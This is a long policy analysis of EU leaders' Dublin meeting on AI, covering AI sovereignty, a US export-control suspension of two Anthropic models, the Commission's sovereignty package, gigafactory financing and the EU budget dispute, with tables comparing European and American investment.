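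The leaders have more power over social security and taxation than over AI models, though mostly within their own countries. The EU treaties let each member state define the basic principles of its social security system, and EU tax laws generally need unanimity. The 27 leaders don't need the Commission's permission to propose changes in pension contributions or unemployment benefit to their national parliaments. A social summit suits these issues because participants can compare national plans and agree on common targets without passing EU legislation. Costa hosted one in Porto in 2021 as Portugal's prime minister.

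His two messages on AI are in tension. In Dublin he wanted companies and public administrations to adopt AI faster, but faster adoption leaves workers less time to retrain. EconoTimes quotes his answer: "Without trust, AI strategy cannot succeed." On this view, adoption depends on protecting people, since employees who expect to lose their jobs to AI will resist it, and patients who distrust a hospital's system will refuse to share their data.

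The argument is sensible for protections that people notice, but it works less well for harms they do not. Voters may go on trusting what they read after someone has used AI to flood a campaign with invented stories, and customers may be content with a service whose owner has driven out every rival. The leaders discussed democratic processes and market concentration in Dublin, but they cannot use trust to judge whether either is in good order. They would need another reason to act on these issues, such as the fairness of an election, and a way to measure the harm.

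The social questions also had less concrete support in Dublin than the economic ones. The Commission president promised a financing proposal, and the Competitiveness Fund is already part of the budget negotiations, while jobs and democracy received only a place on the programme of a 2027 summit. Costa had already spoken of ethics and the social model in July, after his meeting with Philippe Aghion, but a speech at a handover ceremony does not commit governments to anything.

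### Verdicts on the meeting

Most of the criticism concerned the lack of commitments. Before the meeting, Stanciuc had proposed judging it by "what the leaders actually commit to", and by that test it failed. Zhao and colleagues noted that there was no new binding financing and concluded that the leaders had left the major decisions to later meetings. They also cited Le Monde, which reported the day after the meeting that the gigafactory plan was still stalled and that its future depended on the budget talks. Their article comes from Xinhua, China's state news agency, which has no reason to praise a European attempt to catch up with China, but the point about financing is plainly correct, and the other newspapers they cite are European.

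One defence of the meeting is that it was informal and so could not commit money. An Irish Times editorial argued similarly that morning that face-to-face diplomacy is valuable even when nobody expects major decisions. The leaders also had a reason to hold back. The fund that is supposed to pay for much of the AI programme is part of a budget they were due to negotiate two weeks later, and a government that promised money for AI in Dublin would have weakened its position in those talks.

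This reply justifies the lack of money but not the vagueness. The competitiveness retreat of February 2026 was also informal, and the leaders left it with a compromise on European preference. In Dublin they produced a list of subjects discussed and some general aims that hardly any government would oppose. They reached no comparable bargain on AI, for example on which parts of the supply chain to build first. Governments had prepared the retreat thoroughly, and its programme had no late addition as pressing as a peace negotiation. Even so, the retreat shows that leaders can agree on more at an informal meeting than they did in Dublin.

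The Dublin meeting covered most of the subjects that members of the European Parliament had listed in their June letter to Costa. However, energy came up as something the AI industry needs at an affordable price, while the members had asked about environmental effects. They had also wanted a special summit as soon as possible. The meeting took place more than four months after the letter, and AI shared the day with other business.

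Another criticism is that the leaders were discussing the wrong remedy. A study by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, had found that many of the planned AI facilities lay outside established research centres, and that relying on foreign chips could create new dependencies. Zhao and colleagues take these findings and the modest productivity figures as signs that money alone may not be enough. The leaders also discussed wider use of AI, which is where productivity gains would have to come from, but the promises made in Dublin were mostly about investment.

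AI does not seem to have drawn much public reaction. On the eve of the meeting, about 1,000 pro-Palestinian demonstrators marched towards the National Gallery of Ireland, where the leaders were having dinner. Some also objected to Europe's military spending and its implications for Irish neutrality.

### AI and the December summit

AI is not confirmed for the agenda of the formal summit on 17 December. Costa could still add it in his invitation letter, but he named February as the date for returning to the subject. The budget is likely to take up most of the time. Costa wants a budget deal by the end of the year, and Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, joked in October that leaders should pack extra shirts for December, according to Newpost. Cyprus also hopes to discuss joining the Schengen area, where people travel without border checks, at the summit.

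AI may still come up indirectly. When the leaders negotiate the size of the Competitiveness Fund, they are also deciding how much EU money could go to AI from 2028. Several governments want a smaller overall budget. Ulf Kristersson, the Swedish prime minister, told reporters in October that his country was "not an ATM for the EU".

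## AI sovereignty and dependence on foreign suppliers

Costa's agenda for Dublin placed AI sovereignty and competitiveness in the first half of the discussion, and risks and international cooperation in the second (Carolan, 2026, *Europe’s AI Future and Security Challenges Take Center Stage at Dublin Summit*). In its basic sense, AI sovereignty means needing no foreign permission to obtain, run and govern important AI. Officials often mean something more demanding, which is that a country should itself control the models, the computing infrastructure and the data (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). A government can meet the first definition without meeting the second. For example, if it has downloaded a foreign model and runs it on its own machines, it needs nobody's permission to continue, even though it built neither the model nor the machines.

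Probably no country can make everything it needs for AI at home. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, cites a joint report by researchers at the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, who found that not even the United States or China could develop AI entirely alone. They described "managed interdependence", in which a country builds its own supply where that is useful and feasible and relies on partners for the rest. A buyer with dependable suppliers in three countries may be safer than one with a single factory at home.

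Data protection, which governs what organisations may do with information about people, is a separate matter. A hospital can follow every rule and keep all its records in Frankfurt, yet still lose access to the American model that processes them. The US government also opposes laws that keep data inside a country, known as "data sovereignty" or "data localisation" laws. In a cable of 18 February 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told diplomats that such laws would "disrupt global data flows" and limit AI and cloud services (CP24, 2026).

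One successful company would not make Europe sovereign either. Mistral is French, so it is a foreign supplier to the other 26 member states, and in an emergency France might put its own hospitals first. Germany did something similar in March 2020, when it banned exports of masks and other protective equipment for about two weeks, even to its EU neighbours. A customer with only one acceptable supplier also has no alternative if that supplier raises its prices or fails.

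### The supply chain, layer by layer

According to EconoTimes, the steering note for Dublin mentioned non-European suppliers of AI software, models, chips, data centres and cloud services. A doctor who uses an AI program to summarise patients' notes relies on all of these, because the program sends the notes to a model that runs on chips in a data centre rented out by a cloud company.

Most of the figures usually cited on this dependence come from EU institutions. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2025 that the EU's share of the global chip industry by value was 9.8% in 2022, and that the Commission expected it to reach only 11.7% by 2030. Nolan cites the Commission and the European Parliament for figures on cloud computing and technology as a whole, and the research group Epoch AI for a figure on computing power. There is no agreed measure of market share for AI models, but investors'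 valuations of the companies give a rough idea of scale. Mistral's valuation reached more than €21 billion in September, according to 24matins' *Face aux géants américains, Mistral AI abat la carte européenne* (2026). Anthropic's had reached $965 billion in May, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

| Layer | Europe's position | What would happen if foreign suppliers stopped |
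|---|---|---|
| Chips | About a tenth of the global industry by value | Installed chips would keep working; growth and replacement would stall |
| Data centres | The US and China control about 90% of AI computing; Europe shares the rest with everyone else | European-owned centres could continue; foreign owners could close theirs |
| Cloud | Non-EU countries supply 70% | Customers could lose service within hours |
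| Models | One developer anywhere near the leaders, with about a fortieth of Anthropic's valuation | Models on the supplier's servers would stop at once; downloaded ones would not |
| Software | Non-EU countries supply more than 80% of all technology | Installed programs would run without updates; online ones would stop |

These figures are rough. The chip figure includes the simpler chips used in cars and factory equipment, which European companies make in large numbers. Europe's share of the processors that train AI is far smaller. The 80% figure covers digital technology in general, so it is only a stand-in for AI software. A valuation reflects what investors expect a company to earn, not how good its models are.

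The last column matters more for sovereignty than the percentages. A European company owns the chips it has bought, but it can use a cloud service or a model on someone else's servers only as long as the supplier keeps providing access. Europe depends on foreign chips at least as much as on foreign models, but a foreign government that wanted to do damage quickly would start by cutting off the models.

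Chips might lose this advantage. For more than a year, members of the US Congress have discussed a Chip Security Act to track the location of exported Nvidia processors, and some drafts include a remote off switch, according to The Next Web's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to play down fears* (2026). The aim is to keep the chips out of China. Nvidia denies that its chips contain an off switch and has urged Congress not to require location checks.

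### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, for defending computer systems. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees.

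The legal basis was export control, which normally requires a licence before sensitive goods or technology go abroad. Under US rules, giving a foreigner access to technology inside the United States can also count as an export. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of these powers against a specific frontier model.

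The order applied by nationality, although journalists often describe it as a ban on foreign countries. It covered a French engineer in California but, as worded, not an American in Paris. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

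The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It complied but objected that a narrow weakness did not justify recalling a commercial product.

Access returned in stages, starting with US organisations. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for some of them, more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to Bove. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the order was withdrawn after 18 days, slightly longer than the two weeks usually cited. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to its other partners, including those abroad.

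Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set conditions for lifting the restrictions: Anthropic had to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on arrangements for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The same month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, without an export order.

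### Was it a "kill switch"?

Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, said the United States held "a real 'kill-switch'" and was more than willing to use it. Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called the cut-off "another wake-up call". Austria suggested that Europe could host Anthropic, and EU finance ministers wanted guaranteed access to its systems. Hosting would have helped little against the June order, because the order applied wherever the user was, and Anthropic would have had to obey it in Austria too as long as it remained an American company.

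Rubio replied in a 16 July cable to US diplomats, which Reuters saw and The Jerusalem Post carried. He wrote that "there is no government 'magic button'" and argued that "pausing narrow uses" of a technology, or testing it for 30 days before release, did not amount to a kill switch. He told diplomats to promote American AI as the best available and to describe building rival systems from the ground up as a waste of time and resources. He added that American companies could build independent infrastructure that would belong to other countries.

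Rubio is right in the literal sense, since Anthropic, rather than an official, switched off the two models. But his cable omits the June order, which covered every use of those models by all foreigners, so "narrow uses" would be a poor description of it. His offer works for data centres, which a customer can own, but not for a model that stays on its developer's servers.

Christakis (2026) makes a better objection in *The Anthropic episode*, arguing that the order may have been a legitimate or disproportionate response to a security concern, but that nobody should read it as a deliberate move against Europe. The facts mostly support him, since Americans also lost access and the controls ended within three weeks. But a European hospital still needs to know whether its tools will keep working, regardless of the motive for restricting access.

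Washington's motives matter for predicting what it will do next. Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations sympathised with the safety concerns, but he told Reuters that the Trump administration used tariffs and sanctions against friends as well as enemies, which made its assurances hard to accept. Europeans feared that the administration might one day use their reliance on American models "as an economic weapon".

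### The argument for European supply

The case for AI sovereignty, as its supporters make it, has four premises:

1. Europe depends on foreign suppliers for AI.
2. The suppliers' governments can cut off access.
3. A cut would do serious harm.
4. European supply would reduce that risk at a bearable cost.

Europe depends on foreign AI suppliers, but they also depend on Europe. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits on chips. The Taiwanese factories that produce Nvidia's AI processors cannot expand without these machines. If Europe's access to foreign AI models were cut, the Netherlands could in theory respond by refusing export licences for the machines.

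Withholding ASML's machines would take effect slowly. Those already in factories would keep working as long as someone could maintain them, so American AI developers might notice little for a year or more, whereas Europeans lost Fable 5 in an evening. The first companies to suffer would be in Taiwan and South Korea. The machines also contain American parts, which gives Washington some control over their export. This leverage is useful to Europe in a long negotiation and may discourage a lasting embargo, but it did not prevent the June order and is unlikely to prevent another like it.

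The June controls also showed that the US government can cut off access. It is still unclear how often it would want to. American companies earn money abroad, and the administration has a programme to export a full range of American AI technology. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral control might bring short-term leverage but encourage allies to reduce their dependence. These are real restraints, and they may help explain why the controls ended so soon.

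Companies can also restrict their services without a government order. In October 2026 Elon Musk's SpaceX slowed down Ukrainian drones that used its satellite network, and Volodymyr Zelensky said this left civilians more exposed to Russian attack. A planned European alternative to SpaceX's Starlink is not due until 2029, Carolan notes. An AI developer could change its terms just as suddenly as SpaceX did.

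The premise about serious harm has the weakest evidence. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. But the model was three days old, so hardly any of them can have depended on it, and they could go back to the model they had used the week before. Greenberg Traurig warned of interruptions mainly for companies whose software called the new models directly or switched to the latest one automatically. The June cutoff is weak evidence of how much harm losing all American models, or American cloud services, would do. The potential harm also grows as companies and public offices adopt AI, which the leaders want them to do faster.

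Open-weight models offer a fallback. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so anyone can download and run the model, and no government can recall the copies. A hospital could normally use an American model and keep an open one as a backup, which would probably be good enough for summarising notes. It would still need chips, a data centre and staff who had practised switching. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so Europe could keep using the versions it had but would depend on Chinese companies for new ones. Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's new model* (2026) describes Mistral's ML4, released in October, as a bet on EU sovereignty in a race between the United States and China.

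Some tasks require the best available model. Losing access to the newest one for even a few weeks could hurt cyber defence, because attackers may have a stronger model.

The cost is the most contested part. The Commission's plans assume €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, data centres, cloud, AI and open-source software. Seen purely as insurance, spending C euros a year is worthwhile if

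p × r × L > C

where p is the chance of a serious cut in a given year, L is the loss it would cause, and r is the share of that loss that European supply would prevent. With C at €42 billion, a one-in-ten chance and half the loss prevented, the cut would have to cost about €840 billion, or some 4.5% of the EU's yearly output. But much of the investment is supposed to earn a return, and only the extra cost of buying European counts as the premium. If that were a tenth of the total, a loss of €84 billion would be enough. The chance and the share prevented are guesses here, so the result shows mainly how much depends on the size of the subsidy.

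European alternatives also have to work when Europe needs them, and Mistral's models still lag behind the leading ones. European data centres run largely on American-designed chips, so building more of them shifts part of the dependence from American computing services to American chips. This is some improvement, because chips already installed in Europe are harder to take away than access to servers in the United States. But it does not remove American influence over how fast Europe can add computing capacity.

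Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, doubts that Europe should try to match the leaders in AI. If their models are only a few percentage points better, she told Nolan, closing the gap may not be worth the cost. She would rather see smaller models that need less electricity and smaller data centres, along with alliances with like-minded countries. She also said that talk of a race benefits the companies that develop AI. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed a similar alliance, in which the EU would pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

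The case for European supply is therefore stronger for a backup than for trying to match the best American models. Essential services need a decent model running on machines that Europeans control, and Europe could probably have that within a few years. Matching the top American models would cost far more, and the main security reason to try is cyber defence.

### Mensch's case and Mistral's interest

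Arthur Mensch, who spoke to the leaders in Dublin, rejects the modest option. Less than three weeks earlier, he had warned that Europe would get "leftovers" if it gave up on frontier AI (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*). The head of DeepL, a German translation company, agreed: "We need our own models."

Events in 2026 give the warning some support. Foreign diplomats complained to Kerry that Anthropic had at first admitted only US participants to Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for Mythos. When the government began to lift the June controls, American organisations got Mythos 5 back before anyone else. "Leftovers" is fairly accurate for the models that governments consider dangerous, but it overstates the position for ordinary use, because European customers can buy most American models on the day of release.

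This doesn't show that Mistral can fill the gap. A European developer that stays behind the leaders also gives its customers weaker models, although the US government can't cut off access to them. For Mensch's argument to work, Mistral would have to catch up or come close enough that the difference doesn't matter. The second possibility puts Mensch's position closer to Wachter's than his language suggests.

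He also has a commercial interest in what he recommends. Mistral raised €3 billion in September, and 24matins describes sovereign AI as a commercial argument for the company as well as a political one. Some of its investors are foreign. Samsung led the round, and the American chip designer Nvidia, the venture firm a16z and ASML also took part, according to *Artificial intelligence, the EU risks being colonized* (O'Sullivan, 2026). An American shareholder does not give Washington the power to switch off Mistral's models, but even Europe's leading AI developer relies on foreign money to grow, which supports the view that sovereignty and self-sufficiency are different.

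### The Commission's package of 3 June 2026

The Commission published its European Technological Sovereignty Package nine days before the cut-off. It contains two bills (the Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act), an open-source strategy, and a roadmap for digital technology and AI in the energy sector. O'Donohoe and Dolan (2026), in *EU Review*, describe two objectives, reducing dependence on US technology and avoiding a conflict with the United States. They add that critics say the package may achieve neither.

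The Chips Act 2.0 bill sets objectives for Europe's semiconductor industry. The first Chips Act, of 2023, aimed to raise the EU's share of world production to 20% by 2030. The auditors' figures suggest the EU will miss this target by a wide margin. New chip factories take years to build, and making advanced AI processors also requires chip designers and large customers, most of whom are outside Europe. The new bill is unlikely to change much for AI before the 2030s.

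The Cloud and AI Development Act is closer to what the leaders discussed. It aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and sets rules for public purchases of cloud services. According to Nolan, only around 10% of cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty standard under the proposal, and the rest would stay open to all suppliers.

Whether 10% is too little depends on which contracts it covers. If they are for defence, police and similar services, the rule protects the state's core functions and leaves other buyers free to choose. But von der Leyen presented the package as a way to protect the technologies that "keep our hospitals running", and a tenth of contracts will not cover much if it has to include health care.

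American cloud companies could end up owning many of Europe's new data centres because they have the money to build them. The European Economic and Social Committee, or EESC (2026), an advisory body of employers, trade unions and other groups, warned in September that the expansion could deepen Europe's dependence unless public funding and procurement supported European providers. It also objected that the plan relied on funding nobody had secured, and that the Commission had not established whether Europe could generate enough electricity for the new centres.

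The open-source strategy is a plan and creates no legal duties. Anyone may read, change and run open-source code, so a ministry can hire another company to maintain its software if the first one withdraws. This makes open source a cheap way to gain some independence in software, although somebody still has to pay for the maintenance. It does little to reduce dependence on foreign cloud services or chips.

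Both bills still need the agreement of the Parliament and the Council of the EU, and the leaders endorsed neither in Dublin.

### Who wants to buy European

Governments disagree most about whether public buyers should favour European suppliers. France supports such a preference, Nordic and Baltic governments oppose it, and Germany and Italy are in between. Their February compromise on a "targeted" preference left open how many AI contracts it would cover.

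Supporters argue that young companies need large, reliable customers. A government contract gives a cloud provider the income to build its next data centre, and American firms have long benefited from their own government's orders. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who heads EuroStack, an industry campaign for European technology, called the package "very feeble". She believed that pressure from Washington had led the Commission to weaken earlier plans for buying European.

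Opponents worry that a tax office limited to three European providers, for example, may pay more for a worse service, and that the providers would have less reason to improve. Small economies such as Estonia and Denmark also export much of what they produce and would suffer if the United States retaliated. In his July cable, Rubio listed restrictions on American technology companies' access to foreign markets among the measures diplomats should oppose.

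Supporters also face the problem of cost. In June the French government announced €655 million of investment in AI, which Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l’Europe de son retard sur l’IA ?* (2026) called derisory beside the hundreds of billions spent in the United States. Public orders could add to this sum without new subsidies, which helps explain their appeal to a government with little money to spare, but the buyers would have to pay for them from their own budgets.

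Governments' purchases do not always match their positions in Brussels. Germany and the Netherlands, like France, have begun to move parts of their public sector away from Microsoft, which they can do without an EU law. The Irish Times' *Is the European Union getting real about ending tech dependence?* (2026) argues that Brussels is moving in the right direction but could push national governments further. The Cloud and AI Development Act gives Brussels limited means to do this, because the Commission has let member states decide how to enforce the procurement rules.

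The votes in the Council of the EU will probably depend on Germany and Italy. Such bills normally need the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The three Nordic and three Baltic members together have about 6% of the population and cannot block a bill alone. Adding Germany would bring their share to about a quarter, still too little, but adding Italy as well would bring it to nearly 38%, which is enough. A strict preference for European suppliers is therefore unlikely to pass unless Germany or Italy adopts the French view.

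## Competitiveness: building AI capacity and using AI

The argument over buying European is partly about whose competitiveness counts, that of companies that sell AI or that of organisations that use it. A region is competitive at producing AI when its companies can sell models and computing power against foreign rivals, and at using AI when its carmakers, banks and hospitals do their work better or more cheaply with AI, whoever made it.

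A country can be good at producing AI and poor at using it, or the reverse. Denmark has no developer of frontier models, yet a larger share of its companies use AI than in any other EU country. The leaders discussed both meanings of competitiveness in Dublin, but the large sums they heard about were for producing AI.

### How an AI gigafactory gets its money

The best-known of these plans is for seven AI gigafactories. Each would have at least 75,000 advanced processors, according to EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), a preliminary presentation for bidders. EuroHPC, through which the EU and 38 participating states buy supercomputers together, counts processors in units of the H100, a chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. A newer chip can count as several H100s, so a site could reach 75,000 with far fewer chips. Four sites would be medium-sized, and the three large ones would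 have at least 100,000 units each. Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (2026) puts one gigafactory at about four times the power of the largest data centres running in the EU.

A consortium of companies and investors will finance, build and run each AI gigafactory. Governments will not pay for construction, but public authorities will commit in advance to buying some of the computing time. EU law also allowed a direct contribution to the equipment, but the Commission chose the purchase guarantee, according to *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), a critique by the digital policy think tank Open Future. The EU may commit up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and the participating states must commit at least as much.

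For a medium site with equipment costing €2.9 billion, the EU would promise to buy about €500 million of computing time, and the host country another €500 million. The consortium would still have to raise the full €2.9 billion, plus the cost of the building, before earning anything. Once the site was open, the consortium would bill the authorities every quarter for the hours delivered. The promised purchases would make lending to the investors less risky.

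The money comes in two phases:

| | Medium site | Large site | All seven sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum processors, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
| EU money, first phase (current budget) | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| Minimum processors, full size | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| EU money, second phase (next budget) | €400 million | €800 million | €4 billion |
| EU and national money, both phases | €1 billion | €2 billion | €10 billion |

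If every site receives the maximum, the EU's €5 billion would cover 17% of an equipment cost of about €29 billion, which is close to the usual headline figure of €30 billion.

Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) notes that only the first €1 billion of EU money is secure. The first phase would use 20% of the public money to supply 37% of the processors. If a processor costs the same in both phases, the first phase would cost about €11 billion, and public buyers would cover less than a fifth of it. Investors would carry the largest share of the risk at the start, when they know least about demand.

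### Choosing the sites, and why the plan is late

A bid must meet several requirements before EuroHPC scores it. The consortium's coordinator must be established in an EU country and under European control. The bidders together need an average turnover above €200 million a year, and within the past three years they must have built and operated an AI data centre with at least 5 megawatts of computing load. The 5-megawatt minimum is low, since a large gigafactory could need more than 100 megawatts, but a higher one might have excluded most European companies.

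EuroHPC then combines three scores. One covers technical quality, finances and the benefit to Europe's AI industry. Another reflects the number of processors and the services on offer, and the last is the price per processor-hour for public users. As of June, EuroHPC had not set the weights. Bidders must quote a price for both phases, although nobody can yet guarantee funding for the second. They may adjust the price later for inflation.

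Several countries can bid together. Nokia, the telecoms company Telia and three other firms plan to spread a gigafactory across Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to Evertiq's *Nokia joins consortium planning AI gigafactory across the Nordics and Baltics* (2026). At least one of their sites would have to reach 75,000 processors. Portugal is bidding with the port of Sines, which has undersea cables and a power supply. The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) reports that the government would put up to €200 million into computing time and EuroHPC would match it. The head of the Luso-German chamber of commerce said German investors were interested but worried about bureaucracy.

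Von der Leyen announced the gigafactories in February 2025. Ministers agreed on the legal basis that December, according to the Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council (Research and space), 9 December 2025* (2025). EuroHPC opened the competition on 30 July 2026, with bids due on 12 November. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reports that in October the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids. The lack of bids does not necessarily mean that companies were uninterested, because bidders for large contracts often wait until the last days and the original deadline was still three weeks away.

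In a further extension on 5 November, EuroHPC moved the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 to give governments time to finish their budget procedures and commit money, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The deadline for large sites stayed at 3 December. Under the rule in EuroHPC's June presentation, national commitments become binding six weeks before bids close, which would be 24 December for medium sites. Until a government commits, a consortium in that country can't know whether it will have the public half of its guarantee.

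The EU's own share has the same problem on a larger scale, since four-fifths of it depends on a long-term budget that doesn't exist yet. Stanciuc blamed the delay on member states' fight over competitiveness spending in that budget.

EuroHPC planned to sign contracts about two months after bids closed, and winners have up to 18 months to start operating. On that schedule, the large sites would open by about August 2028 and the medium ones by about October. The expansion may take another year, so the full 600,000 processors would be running in late 2029 at the earliest, nearly five years after the announcement.

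### What €20, €200, €30 and €500 billion stand for

The sums that EU officials have named since 2025 overlap, and nobody should add them up.

| Sum | First named | Purpose | Public and private money | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €200 billion | February 2025 | InvestAI: AI investment of all kinds | €150 billion in pledges from companies and investors; €50 billion from an EU initiative | Five years for the pledges; not stated for the rest |
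| €20 billion | February 2025 | A gigafactory fund within the €200 billion | Mixed; accounts differ on the private share | Not stated |
| About €30 billion | July 2026, repeated in Dublin | Up to seven gigafactories | €10 billion public, €20 billion private | Current and next long-term budgets |
| At least €500 billion | November 2026, in Dublin | Technological sovereignty, mainly computing | Mostly private; no split stated | Not stated |

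Von der Leyen reached the €200 billion figure by adding €150 billion from an industry initiative to the EU's €50 billion, according to European Newsroom, so not all of it was public money. Investors' pledges may also include AI projects in Europe that they would have backed anyway.

The €20 billion and €30 billion figures are for two versions of the same plan. The 2025 version was a €20 billion fund for up to five gigafactories, or €4 billion each, according to ERA Portal Austria (2025). Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* reports that the EU raised the number to seven after strong interest from potential bidders, which makes the €30 billion plan worth about €4.3 billion per site. Most of the extra money therefore pays for two more sites, not for larger budgets at each one. The private share of the newer plan is also €20 billion. EconoTimes' *Von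 der Leyen Cites at Least €500 Billion Computing Investment Need* (2026) still lists the original fund separately, as a proposal awaiting approval that should attract at least an equal amount of private money.

Accounts of the €500 billion differ on what it would buy. B.T.'s *Von der Leyen* (2026) describes it as investment in computing power, and trend.at's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026) adds the development of Europe's own frontier models. By the end of November it also included energy and the mining of minerals for chips, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (2026). In its June technology plans, the Commission had assumed €422 billion over ten years for a similar list, so the new figure may revise that estimate. EconoTimes rightly calls it a stated need rather than a funding goal that the EU has adopted.

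Because the €500 billion figure has no stated period, nobody will be able to tell in 2030 whether Europe is on course. Spread over four years, it is €125 billion a year, and over ten years it is €50 billion a year.

### The Competitiveness Fund and the budget dispute

Von der Leyen expects part of the €500 billion to come from the next long-term budget, mainly from the European Competitiveness Fund. The Commission proposed the fund in July 2025 to combine 14 existing programmes, so that a company could take a technology from research to production without applying to a different scheme at each stage. The Commission proposed a total of about €409 billion over seven years, including €175 billion for the research programme Horizon Europe. Just over €50 billion was for digital technology, with no fixed share for AI.

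Even if all the digital money went to AI, it would cover about a tenth of €500 billion. The second phase of the gigafactories needs only €4 billion from the EU, or about 8% of the proposed digital money, so it could go ahead even if the fund were cut sharply. A late agreement is the more immediate danger, because EuroHPC cannot commit the money until the fund is agreed.

Governments disagree about the size of the budget, how to divide it and where the revenue should come from. In July 2025, Germany rejected the Commission's proposed total of nearly €2 trillion within hours, saying it could not justify such an increase while governments were cutting at home. The Dutch finance minister also called the total too high, and Sweden agrees. All three want more of the money to go to competitiveness, so farm payments and regional aid would have to shrink more than the overall budget.

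Spain had argued for roughly doubling the budget, to 2% of the EU's economic output. France backs joint investment in technology but defends farm payments. NewsIreland.EU reports that Ireland's prime minister, Micheál Martin, has fought cuts to those payments and rejected a digital tax. Ireland hosts the European headquarters of several American technology companies and wants to keep them. Poland receives more from the budget than it pays in. It could lose a lot if money moves from regional aid to a fund for the strongest applicants, many of which are in western Europe.

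A new source of revenue could ease these conflicts. Gessant's *MFF, competitiveness, Ukraine and Middle East on agenda for European Council* quotes Costa's letter for the June summit, in which he called such sources "decisive for matching our ambitions with the necessary means". But new EU revenue needs the agreement of all 27 governments and ratification in each country, so a government can block a tax because it dislikes that tax or because it doesn't want a larger budget.

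Supporters of the fund argue that 27 separate subsidy programmes would be worse. Germany can afford to subsidise its own data centres but Latvia can't, and companies would move to wherever the subsidy was highest. A common fund also lets the EU finance one large site instead of several small ones. The EU loses part of that advantage when it spreads sites across countries for political reasons. EuroHPC expects the seven gigafactories to be in at least seven member states, so if the seven best bids came from three countries, some of them would lose to weaker ones.

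### The gigafactories beside American spending

Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned capital spending of about $220 billion for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These plans total about $740 billion, or about €645 billion at the exchange rates used in two articles on the EU's gigafactory plan. Foo's *EU aims for seven AI gigafactories with €10 billion plan* converted €10 billion to $11.5 billion in July, and ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) converted it to $11.4 billion.

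The whole gigafactory plan, at €30 billion, equals about 17 days of that. This compares a one-off sum with a yearly one, so the table converts the European sums into yearly averages, using assumed periods where officials have given none.

| European sum | Assumed period | Average per year | Share of the four companies' 2026 spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public money for gigafactories, €10 billion | 6.5 years, the length of the main contract | €1.5 billion | 0.2% |
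| Gigafactories in total, €30 billion | 3 years of building | €10 billion | 1.6% |
| InvestAI, €200 billion | 5 years | €40 billion | 6% |
| Stated need, €500 billion | 7 years, one long-term budget | €71 billion | 11% |

The comparison overstates the gap, because the European figures cover particular programmes while the American ones cover everything the companies build, including Amazon's warehouses. The companies also spend some of the money in Europe. Correcting for both would still leave a large gap. If Europe aims to match the American companies' computing power, €30 billion will not be enough, and neither will €500 billion unless the companies cut their spending sharply.

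The gigafactories could still be worth the money without outspending Amazon, because they could give European researchers and young companies computing time that they now struggle to get.

### Electricity, and a 15% share of the world's compute

A large site uses as much electricity as a small city. An H100 processor draws up to 0.7 kilowatts, and its share of the power for the server and cooling roughly doubles that. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 100,000 of them need 140 megawatts, or about 1.2 terawatt-hours a year if they run constantly. Newer chips do the same work with less electricity, so the real figure should be lower.

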